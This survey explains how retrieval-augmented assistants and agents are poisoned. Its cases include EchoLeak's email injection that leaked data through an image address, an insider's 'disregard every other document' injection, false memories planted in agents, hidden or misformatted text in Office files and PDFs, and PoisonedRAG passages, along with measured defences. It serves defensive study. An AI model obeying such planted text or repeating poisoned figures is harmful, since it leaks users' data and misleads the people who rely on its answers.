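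Critics of the "LLM grooming" theory, which holds that propagandists plant text to influence language models, say that chatbots seldom repeat the propaganda and often flag its sources as disputed. They attribute most failures to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reputable sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) and Lawfare describe data voids as openings that a hostile state can target. The two explanations are compatible. When only one network has published a story, its pages will dominate the search results for that story, and a test built from such stories will produce more failures than ordinary use would. The network can clearly write to the web that chatbots search, but the evidence that it changed any model through training is weak.

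DFRLab also found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, which X users attach to misleading posts. A developer could therefore exclude all 150 sites and still ingest a Wikipedia article that relies on one of them.

### Are internal documents safer?

Even an index with no web pages, only documents that a company's staff have chosen to keep, can contain text from outsiders. Many internal stores include such text, and the mailbox is the clearest example.

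EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs, a security research team, discovered it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions phrased as an ordinary business request, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential files. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

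Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in commercial use, but it was a demonstration. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it. Any stranger with an employee's email address had write access, but stealing data also depended on several separate weaknesses in Copilot's filters. Most of the fixes that Reddy and Gujral discuss block the consequences of a hostile email. They also mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages, which would remove the write access but make the assistant less useful.

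Suppliers also contribute price lists, manuals and contracts, which employees file with the company's own documents. Some suppliers sell whole datasets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses. A buyer who checks a sample will probably miss a few planted entries among millions.

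Insiders are the hardest to exclude because writing documents is part of their job. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested what an insider could do with Copilot and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product. In their invented company, a saleswoman called Eve wrote a false sales report and shared it with Bob, a director who already had access to the genuine report by Alice, a manager. When Bob asked Copilot about sales, it presented both reports with links, so he could see that they conflicted. The attack worked only after Eve added a sentence telling Copilot to disregard every other document. Copilot then reported Eve's figures and left out Alice's.

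This attack was demonstrated on one product in 2024, and the false document that worked also contained a prompt injection. Without the injection, it failed because Copilot had also found the correct information. The fake "Updated travel limits" page on the company wiki might fail the same way if the assistant also retrieves the genuine policy.

### What permissions do not check

Eve broke no access rule, since she was allowed to create a file and Bob was allowed to read it. The permissions that a connector copies into an index determine who may read a chunk, not whether its author has any authority on the subject. Read permissions don't hinder an attacker like Eve, who wants as many colleagues as possible to read her file.

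RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe Copilot as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers for them. A connector's service account makes this kind of trick easier. When Bob opens a report himself, he sees whose folder it is in and who owns it. The connector fetches Alice's report and Eve's through the same login and stores both as chunks in the same format. Unless the developer passes the authors' names to the model and explains what they mean, the model receives two passages that appear equally authoritative.

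Microsoft's wiki connector copies the names of authors and last editors. But a name alone doesn't give the model a way to determine whether someone who edited the hotel limits is on the finance team, which sets them, or is a trainee. To provide that information, somebody would have to record who is responsible for each subject and keep the list up to date.

Authorship can also become misleading as people reuse answers. Suppose Bob pastes Eve's false figures from a Copilot answer into a strategy paper. The figures then appear under a director's name, so a rule that trusts directors will let them through. RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn of this kind of spread and note that Eve could have deleted her original by then.

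Permissions also go stale, because the index holds a copy of them from the last sync. If Alice shares a confidential file with the wrong person and withdraws access a minute later, the index may keep applying the old rule until the connector checks again. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that Copilot even kept using deleted files for a time. More frequent permission checks, such as those Microsoft has since introduced for its wiki connector, shorten the delay. But they do little against poisoning, because revoking Eve's edit access doesn't remove what she has already written.

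Internal documents are easiest to trust when the corpus is small. If only three named finance employees can edit the indexed pages, and they never paste in text from outside, an attacker needs one of their passwords or their cooperation. Employees also take a personal risk that an anonymous website owner does not, because the file carries their name, so far fewer would try to poison an index than could. This protection disappears once an administrator connects the company's mailboxes to the same index, because outsiders can then add text to it by sending an email.

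### Memory that an agent writes for itself

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Many agents and chat assistants save notes between sessions, for example that a user prefers aisle seats. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such notes, describes the process as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the full record of that session, and U is whatever the system does to update its notes. The record includes every web page and email that the agent read, so anyone who wrote one of them can influence the memory without having access to it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that earlier attacks mostly assumed the attacker could reach the memory store or the agent directly.

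Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which outside text gets written down:

- The text contains an instruction to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent has a standing order to save anything relevant, and the text looks relevant.
- The agent runs out of room, summarises the session and includes the text in the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker supplied.

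The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model. The attacker's content entered memory in 34 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on HERMES. Once there, it affected a later session in 17 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 65 per cent on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. HERMES did worse because it saves more freely and loads its notes into every session, while OpenClaw consults its notes only when the agent decides to search them. A plausible false fact with no instruction attached entered OpenClaw's memory only 8 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for HERMES. In many of the tests, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as external data, instead of letting the agent find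 it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read. The strongest method planted a false memory in 5.5 to 99.8 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, the memory system and the kind of memory. GPT-5.5 stored more than 90 per cent of the false memories in its usual setup, but fewer when the researchers gave it a rival assistant's document and memory handling. Attacks tried by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites worked in 24 of 25 cases on each. The researchers chose these attacks because they had already succeeded in the main tests, so the result shows that deployed products were vulnerable in spring 2026 but isn't a typical success rate.

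Companies have already tried this on real users. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. Most were attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a business website. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received the prompt as the user's own words, so a rule against obeying outside documents would not have stopped it. All the companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and free online tools existed for making such buttons. Microsoft did not measure how many of the prompts succeeded. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer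 reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot.

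## Text extraction: when the pipeline and the reader see different documents

An attacker who can get a file into a source can hide the false claim from people who open the file. Suppose the employee who wants a better hotel attaches a spreadsheet to the wiki's travel page. Her manager opens it in Excel, sees the correct limit and has no reason to remove it. The connector fetches the same file, but its extractor may produce a different figure because it processes the file differently from Excel.

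Extraction divergence is a difference between what a person sees in a document and the text an extractor produces from it. In Li's notation, an extractor turns a file f into a text E(f), and an application R displays a human view H_R(f). The view depends on R because applications such as Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can display the same file differently. A difference between E(f) and H_R(f) is useful to an attacker if it changes the answer to a question somebody is likely to ask.

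An extractor chooses what to read, how to interpret values and what order to put text in, and any of these choices can make the extracted text differ from what a reader sees. An Office file is a compressed archive of many parts, including comments, speaker notes and image descriptions, and an extractor may include a row that Excel hides or skip a footer that Word prints on every page. A spreadsheet stores each number separately from the rule for displaying it, and the extractor may ignore that rule. A slide stores coordinates for its text boxes but no reading order, so the extractor may put them in the wrong order.

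Li's main example concerns the interpretation of values. The total in a budget spreadsheet is stored as 1,000,000, and its number format tells Excel to divide by 1,000 for display:

displayed value = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $1,000

A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but be formatted to display 1,000. A manager who opens the file then approves a budget of 1,000 dollars, while an assistant working from the extracted text reports 1,000,000. Li ran seven spreadsheet extractors on such a cell, and only Apache Tika, a widely used open-source extractor, applied the format. The other six passed on the stored number. But in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested formats that replace a number with fixed text or display nothing, and every spreadsheet tool in the study, including Tika, passed on the stored value.

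The stored number, 1,000,000, is sometimes the real amount, because accountants scale figures like this to keep a column headed "in thousands" readable. The attacker's version misleads the manager because it has no such heading. An honest file can also mislead a model if the extractor passes on the heading with the unscaled number, since the model could reasonably conclude that the budget is a billion dollars.

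### How common the differences are

To find out where extractors diverge, Li analysed the source code of popular extraction libraries and listed the places in an Office file that can hold text, which Li calls channels. Li then put a unique marker in each channel, ran ten extractors and searched their output for the markers. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what Office shows by default, and all ten extractors diverged in at least one channel.

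| Format | Channels exposing hidden text | Channels dropping visible text | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Exposes speaker notes, hidden slides, text beyond the slide's edge |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Drops headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes |
| Excel | 5 | 3 | Exposes hidden sheets and rows; drops chart text |
| Total | 19 | 12 | |

Li tested reading order separately, using a slide with four boxes that any person would read in the order A, B, C, D. Two of the five PowerPoint extractors produced C, A, D, B and two produced B, A, D, C. Only Docling, an open-source converter from IBM, got the order right.

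The features behind these differences are common in ordinary files. Li examined 2,229 real documents from a public research collection and national open-data portals. Speaker notes appeared in 71 per cent of presentations and footers in 56 per cent of Word documents. Hidden text appeared in 7 per cent of Word documents, and 7 per cent of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value. A scanner that blocked every file with speaker notes would block most presentations.

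These counts depend on which view of a file is taken to be what a human sees. For PowerPoint, Li uses the slide show, which doesn't display speaker notes. Liu and colleagues use the editing window, where notes have their own area, so they don't count notes as hidden. They confirmed 21 ways to make an extractor's output differ from what Office displays, and found at least one of the file features these rely on in 17.5 per cent of 4,263 ordinary files. They also found hidden sheets in under 2 per cent of spreadsheets, compared with Li's 6 per cent. The difference is probably due to the samples coming from different places.

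### Misleading an assistant without an instruction

Li built five kinds of attack document from these differences and paired each with a clean version:

- **Hidden claim.** A compliance report contains an invisible sentence claiming a security certification that the company doesn't have.
- **Missing footer.** A pump manual states its maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, only in the footer.
- **Number format.** A document displays a total of 1,000 dollars and stores 1,000,000.
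- **Box order.** A slide reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but its three text boxes come out of many extractors in reverse.
- **Split word.** An invisible "un" sits directly before the visible word "authorized".

In October 2026 Li tried each attack ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which write and run programs. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy.

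| System | Hidden claim | Missing footer | Number format | Box order | Split word | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 86% |
| Codex (agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 82% |
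| Claude Code (agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity (agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

The attacks succeeded in 64 per cent of the 400 trials. Results differed widely between products from the same company. Google's Gemini assistant failed every time, while its Antigravity agent failed 22 per cent of the time. The gap between Anthropic's Claude and Claude Code was almost as large. Claude Code and Antigravity did well because they usually unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In one case, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. The other two agents mostly relied on the output of a standard extractor.

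The success rates are less general than 400 trials might suggest, because Li used only a few documents per attack, and ten trials mainly test whether a system repeats its behaviour on the same file. Li asked the assistants only to summarise the file but gave each agent a question or task suited to the document, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

A further experiment showed that extraction caused the errors. Li gave three current models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) only the extracted text and a neutral question. All three gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials of the four attacks tested when the text came from the attack documents, and were always right when it came from the clean versions. A more capable model can't recover a display rule that the extractor has discarded. Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the individual items, but they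 added up because the extractor had left those unscaled as well.

Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a larger set of documents. They planted a false fact in 210 files, ten for each of their 21 mechanisms, and submitted the files to four companies' APIs. Across 8,400 trials, the responses repeated the false fact 48 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the company. When the team removed the mechanism from the same files, the false fact appeared in none of 840 trials. The same 16 mechanisms worked on three Claude models of very different ability, all served by the same extraction software.

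A routine software update can also change which text a pipeline extracts. Liu and colleagues found that version 3.8.3 of pandoc, a popular document converter, missed text placed outside the page, while version 3.10 included it. An operator who upgrades to get more complete text may start indexing text that no reader can see. A new release can affect many products at once, because the sixteen open-source projects in the team's survey rely on a small set of extractors.

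None of these attacks needs an instruction, so a detector for indirect prompt injection will let through the figure 1,000,000 and the word "unauthorized". The footer attack doesn't even add text, since the attacker only chooses where to put a true sentence. The files are valid and contain no malicious code, so a virus scanner would have nothing to detect.

PDFs allow similar attacks, including some that don't use hidden text. A PDF specifies the shape to draw on the page separately from the character that software should read, so a page can show one word while the extractor gets another. This separation has legitimate uses in search and accessibility. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) catalogued 25 such mismatches between the page and the extracted text. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

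*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) had already tested this stage of RAG systems. It applied 19 techniques to Word, PDF and web files and ran the files through five popular data loaders, another name for extractors. The team's code page, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, divides the techniques into injection, which adds text that people can't see, and obfuscation, which garbles visible text for software, for instance by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. The attacks succeeded in 74.4 per cent of 357 scenarios. This figure is not comparable with Li's 64 per cent, because it measures success against the loaders, while Li counted misleading answers. Castagnaro and colleagues also succeeded against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

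Most of the newer tests upload a file directly to an assistant. In a company's index, the altered text must also end up in a chunk that the retriever returns for the right question. These studies are therefore strong evidence that planted text can survive extraction, but weaker evidence of how often it reaches an answer. Indexing does help the attacker in one way, because the colleague who later asks about hotels is not the manager who checks the spreadsheet, and may never open the file and notice that it shows another figure.

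### Sanitising the text

The easiest remedy is to strip suspicious material while converting a document. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how well this works on 6,200 pages made to resemble social media posts. Unlike Li's documents, these pages contained instructions, and an attack counted as successful if the model followed one. The instructions were in hidden passages, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, and sequences with invisible characters.

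Guo and Wei tested two kinds of cleaning. Sanitising removes hidden passages and risky attributes from the page's markup. Unicode normalisation converts unusual character variants to standard ones and deletes invisible characters. A third defence requires the model to cite the retrieved text in every sentence of its answer. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Location of the instruction | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All three defences |
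|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Each kind of cleaning mostly stops the tricks it was designed for, and neither does much about screen-reader labels. The final column also includes the citation rule, so its results can't be credited to cleaning alone. Guo and Wei also tested instructions adapted to get around the defences on 2,350 real web pages. The attack success rate rose to 28.9 per cent without defences, 15.8 per cent with sanitising and 5.4 per cent with all three defences.

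Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. With both in place, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. The models in these tests, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Current models may follow planted instructions more or less often, but the same text would get past the cleaning.

Almost half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in the visible body of the page, which a sanitiser is designed to leave in place. For the same reason, sanitising can't fix the budget spreadsheet, where the misleading number is in a visible cell.

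PDF filters have similar gaps. When Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in safety filters, it removed text of nearly zero size but let through most of the other hidden text and the mismatched characters. In their tests, the Kimi assistant mostly ignored whole hidden paragraphs but often accepted a few hidden characters added to the end of a visible code.

### Checking the file before flattening it

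Extraction reduces a document to plain text, discarding the formatting and layout that could reveal hidden sentences. A sentence that is white, microscopic or outside the page in the original PDF looks like any other sentence in the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested whether a detector does better if it can use the file's structure as well as its text.

The dataset contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions. The rest are clean originals or "confounders", harmless variants of the same documents that make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising side effects of how the files were made. The training and test files come from different base documents.

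The best detector combined structural features, such as counts of white or off-page text, with features of the extracted text. On 2,919 test files it caught 971 of the 973 injected ones and raised 78 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged files that really were injected, was 971/1,049, or 0.926. Its recall, the share of injected files that it flagged, was 971/973, or 0.998. The F1 score combines the two:

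F1 = 2 × 0.926 × 0.998 / (0.926 + 0.998) ≈ 0.960

Detectors that used only one kind of evidence did worse. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught a quarter of the injected files. The better of two models trained on structure alone reached an F1 of 0.651. The exception was a simple word-counting classifier, which got a perfect score because it had learned to recognise generated phrases, such as the marker text that the generator had wrapped around every hidden instruction. The researchers removed those markers from the text given to the combined detector.

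Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their detector is broadly robust. Every file was a synthetic one-page PDF built from one of fourteen templates, and one program had inserted all the hidden text. When they left a family of attacks out of the training data, the results varied. For instructions hidden as acrostics, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. They didn't test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

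The detector was 95.9 per cent accurate on the injected files and their confounders, which implies that practically all 78 false alarms were confounders rather than clean originals. Its usefulness to a company would therefore depend on how many of the company's documents have harmless oddities like those of the confounders.

Other work suggests that how informative a flag is varies by format and source. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that checks PDFs for the structures behind their 25 gaps. It flagged suspect fonts in 0.24 per cent of ordinary web PDFs but in 6.81 per cent of academic papers. They inspected 30 of these flagged fonts, and all were harmless products of common typesetting software. For Office files, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of their 21 mechanisms use features that occur in under 2 per cent of files, which makes a flag informative. Flags for the other five, which include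 hidden columns and image descriptions, would mostly lead staff to ordinary documents.

### Rendering pages to images

A system that renders each page to an image and reads text from the image gets nearly the same view as a person. The image leaves out hidden text, includes footers, and shows numbers as the application formatted them. Li saw the benefit of this approach in Notion, a note-taking application that lets users choose between models. With Grok 4.6, Notion also used images of the pages, and all five attacks failed. With Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it answered from extracted text alone, and all five succeeded every time.

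Rendering a PDF and running optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image back into text, is slow and therefore expensive. Liu and Ming measured over 20 seconds per academic PDF, compared with under 0.3 seconds for their structural scanner. To save money, a company may render only some documents. On Gemini's website, none of the 25 PDF gaps worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked on a 120-page document with the attack on the last page. Liu and Ming infer that the site switches to text extraction for long documents, probably to save money, without telling users.

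One way to save time is to render only the suspicious passages. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches the extracted text for phrases resembling prompts, such as a request for a positive review. It then renders the part of the page where such a phrase should appear, runs OCR on it and reports any words that are in the text but not in the image. The tool detected the hidden prompts in all 26 test documents, which used nine ways of hiding text. Across 3,402 documents, its false-positive rate was about 0.092 per cent. But PhantomLint compares only passages that look like prompts, so it would never check the budget total or a false hotel limit.

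Li's defence, Prism, uses a small program to apply the Office file format's rules directly, without rendering, wherever those rules determine what a person will see. The program leaves out hidden text, includes footers that appear on the page and works out how Excel would display each number. Where the rules leave something open, such as the reading order of text boxes, Prism renders the document with two separate engines and has a vision model read both images. If the two readings disagree, Prism reports the passage as ambiguous.

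In Li's tests, Prism recovered the text as a human reader would see it in all five attack documents and in 28 further variants. Ordinary extracted text from the variants had misled the three models in all 84 answers, while Prism's text misled them in none. Prism also recovered the correct reading order on all 14 test slides that had only one. When used to check 193 harmless files, it flagged 5, several of which contained a real difference between the extracted text and what a reader sees.

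The rule-based part takes about half a millisecond per document, far less than ordinary extraction, but rendering takes about 12 seconds. Only 4 per cent of spreadsheets and 21 per cent of Word documents in Li's sample would need rendering, so the average time is about 0.5 seconds per spreadsheet and 2.5 seconds per Word document. Nearly every presentation needs it, so 10,000 presentations would take about 33 hours on one machine. This is practical for an index because each version of a document has to be processed only once.

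Prism's rule-based part doesn't yet cover PowerPoint text, chart text in Excel or Excel's print headers. Text in a half-point font got past it in one test, and Li hasn't tested whether the rendering step would catch such text. An attacker could also use visible text on a page to try to influence the vision model that reads it. Rendering isn't a perfect reference either, because one of Li's two engines displayed the budget's number format incorrectly.

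The choice among these remedies depends on which attacks matter most to the operator. Sanitising takes little enough computation to run on every document, and it removes much of the hidden text on web pages. Structural checks take only slightly more and suit sources where the suspicious features are rare. People approve documents such as contracts and budgets by looking at them, so for these only comparing the extracted text with the displayed page addresses the problem. None of the three remedies helps when the false hotel limit is visible on the page, because the extracted text then matches what the reader sees.

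### Security flaws in extractors

Extractors also have ordinary software vulnerabilities, which Li's study deliberately leaves out. In December 2025 the Apache Software Foundation published an advisory about a critical flaw in Tika (CVE-2025-66516). A PDF with a specially crafted form could make Tika follow references to outside resources, which might let an attacker read sensitive data or send requests to a company's internal servers. The foundation had announced the flaw in August as a problem in Tika's PDF module, but the fault was in the core library, so anyone who had updated only the module was still exposed. Cleaning the extracted text does not help, because the damage happens while Tika is processing the file. The fix is to install the corrected core library. Running extractors on an isolated machine without network access or stored passwords can limit the harm from future flaws of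 this kind.

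## Embedding and search: how a few passages can decide an answer

Suppose the false hotel limit survives extraction and enters the index as one chunk among thousands. It has no effect until somebody asks about hotels, and then only if the retriever returns it and the model repeats its figure. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built an attack around these two requirements. For a target question Q and a false answer R, a planted passage P must meet two conditions:

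- **Retrieval condition.** P is among the k chunks that score highest for Q.
- **Generation condition.** The model answers R when P is the only passage it receives.

A real system gives the model several passages, so meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the attack works. But a passage that produces the false answer on its own should be more likely to produce it alongside others.

The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question would rank very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. A language model writes the part that states the false answer, and the attacker checks that a model given only this text repeats that answer. Producing a text that passed this check took fewer than three attempts on average.

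The other part makes the passage rank high. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever, so they start the passage with the question itself, which makes the two texts more similar. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a product uses a publicly available one. A program then adjusts the wording to raise the passage's score, which takes about 26 seconds per passage and can leave the opening garbled. In both versions, the attacker cannot read the rest of the index or query the system's language model.

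### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question sets: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages). They chose 100 factual questions from each set, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, and planted five passages per question. The retriever returned five passages for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 per cent of questions, respectively. Across eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, its success rate ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. The white-box attack was not clearly better, at 74 to 99 per cent.

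Planting only one of the two parts shows what each contributes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of retrieved passages that were planted, then the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| False claim only | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question and false claim | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

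Texts that only repeated the question filled the search results but almost never produced the false answer. Texts that contained only the false claim did surprisingly well, especially on HotpotQA, probably because its questions are long and a text that answers one repeats much of its wording. An ordinary page titled "Updated travel limits" might therefore rank well without any tricks.

These rates count every response that contains the false answer, including a few that mention it and then reject it. When the researchers checked GPT-4's responses to the Natural Questions set by hand, the black-box rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

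The attack also had little effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. Across 1,000 such questions, the black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3 per cent and changed none of the answers. An operator who tests the system on a general sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages before using them, still gave the false answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time. Such checks mostly measure relevance, and planted passages are relevant to the question. An agent that searched in several steps gave the false answer 52 to 72 per cent of the time.

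Zou and colleagues tried four defences. Rewording the question before the search reduced the black-box attack's success rate to 87, 93 and 79 per cent. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, would also have discarded many genuine passages, because the false claims were fluent. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, since each planted passage was worded differently. Retrieving more passages helped more than the other defences.

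### Why a large index gives little protection

Five passages are about 0.0002 per cent of the Natural Questions corpus. That sounds negligible, but a retriever ranks chunks and ignores what share of the index they make up. The position of a planted passage p in the results for a question q is

rank(p) = 1 + the number of chunks c with cos(q, c) > cos(q, p)

In the earlier example, the embedding of the hotel question was (0.8, 0.6, 0). The chunk with the real limit scored 0.96, and the chunk about receipts scored 0.36. Suppose the embedding of the fake page is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), which has a length of almost exactly 1. The fake page scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98 and ranks first.

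If the company adds a million chunks about receipts, parking and printer repairs, none of them scores above 0.98, so the fake page still ranks first. At least five chunks would have to score higher to push it out of the top five. A larger index helps only if it contains more text about hotel spending.

Zou and colleagues checked this by reusing their questions on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. That index was nearly eight times the size of the original Natural Questions corpus, and black-box success on those questions fell from 97 to 95 per cent. On the same index, success was 100 per cent for one of the other two question sets and 94 per cent for the other.

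### What else reaches the model

The other retrieved passages matter much more. If k is 1, the model receives only the fake hotel limit, and if k is 5, it also receives the genuine one. But if the employee plants five pages that all score 0.98, they fill the top five and the model never receives the genuine policy.

Zou and colleagues' main test was close to this last case, because they planted as many passages as the retriever returned. They also fixed the number of planted passages among the five and measured black-box success in per cent:

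| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the system gave the false answer about half the time. The other four were not necessarily good evidence, though. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly, so in some cases nothing in the results contradicted the false claim.

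This also explains why raising k is an incomplete defence. With k at 50, the five planted passages made up only a tenth of the retrieved text, yet the black-box attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with k at 50 and GPT-3.5, and it succeeded on 67, 87 and 64 per cent of questions from the three sets. The gap between 41 and 87 per cent is hard to interpret because the two studies used different language models and separately written passages.

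Extra passages help only if they address the question. If the assistant retrieves 45 more chunks about parking and receipts, none of them will contradict a false hotel limit of 400 dollars. A company that states the correct limit in its policy, staff handbook and booking guide, and keeps all three up to date, has three chunks that contradict the false one.

### When the retrieved passages disagree

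An attacker who can plant only one passage usually needs the model to base its answer on that passage rather than on the genuine evidence. *PoisonedRAG* found that some attacks failed because the planted text mentioned the correct answer by chance. Later researchers mentioned it deliberately, to discredit it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows one planted text per question, and one of its two variants presents the correct answer as out of date. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested a passage that names the correct answer, denies it and gives reasons for the false one.

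In their comparison of five such single-passage attacks on eight models, no attack was the strongest on every model. The denial attack had the highest success rate with Mistral-7B on all three question sets, but other attacks did better on some other models. The attacks also lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another. An operator who tests a new model against only one kind of attack could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

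*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates from 46.7 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 93.3 per cent for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60 per cent. It used only 15 scenarios, so GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by just two, a less convincing gap than the one between either model and Llama 4.

Part of a model's resistance may come from what it learned in training. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave models passages with altered facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0 per cent of the questions correctly, and 73.5 per cent when the prompt told it to override passages that conflicted with established facts. Three Claude models scored 76 to 79 per cent without that instruction. However, Gemini had generated the altered passages, which may have made them less misleading to another company's models.

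Telling a model to check established facts does little to protect an answer about a company's hotel limit, because the model is unlikely to have learned the limit in training. Most poisoning tests use public trivia, where the model's training can help it resist false passages. It lacks that help with private documents, so in this respect the tests may understate the danger to an internal assistant.

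Even when a model can answer correctly from its training, it often follows a retrieved document that contradicts the correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had changed. The documents were based on genuine but outdated sources, and no attacker was involved. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without retrieval, but got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document per question. This was a small stress test, and the model received no current document to correct the old one.

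The wording of the prompt made a large difference in the same study. With a neutral prompt, outdated documents overturned 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a Qwen model's. With an instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Adding the current date to the prompt helped little, but stating exactly when the old guidance stopped applying greatly helped the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B then switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested, and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47.

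A simpler remedy, ranking newer documents higher, reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. This would help the company that still has an outdated travel policy from 2023 on its wiki. It could backfire against deliberate poisoning, because a page planted yesterday is newer than the genuine policy.

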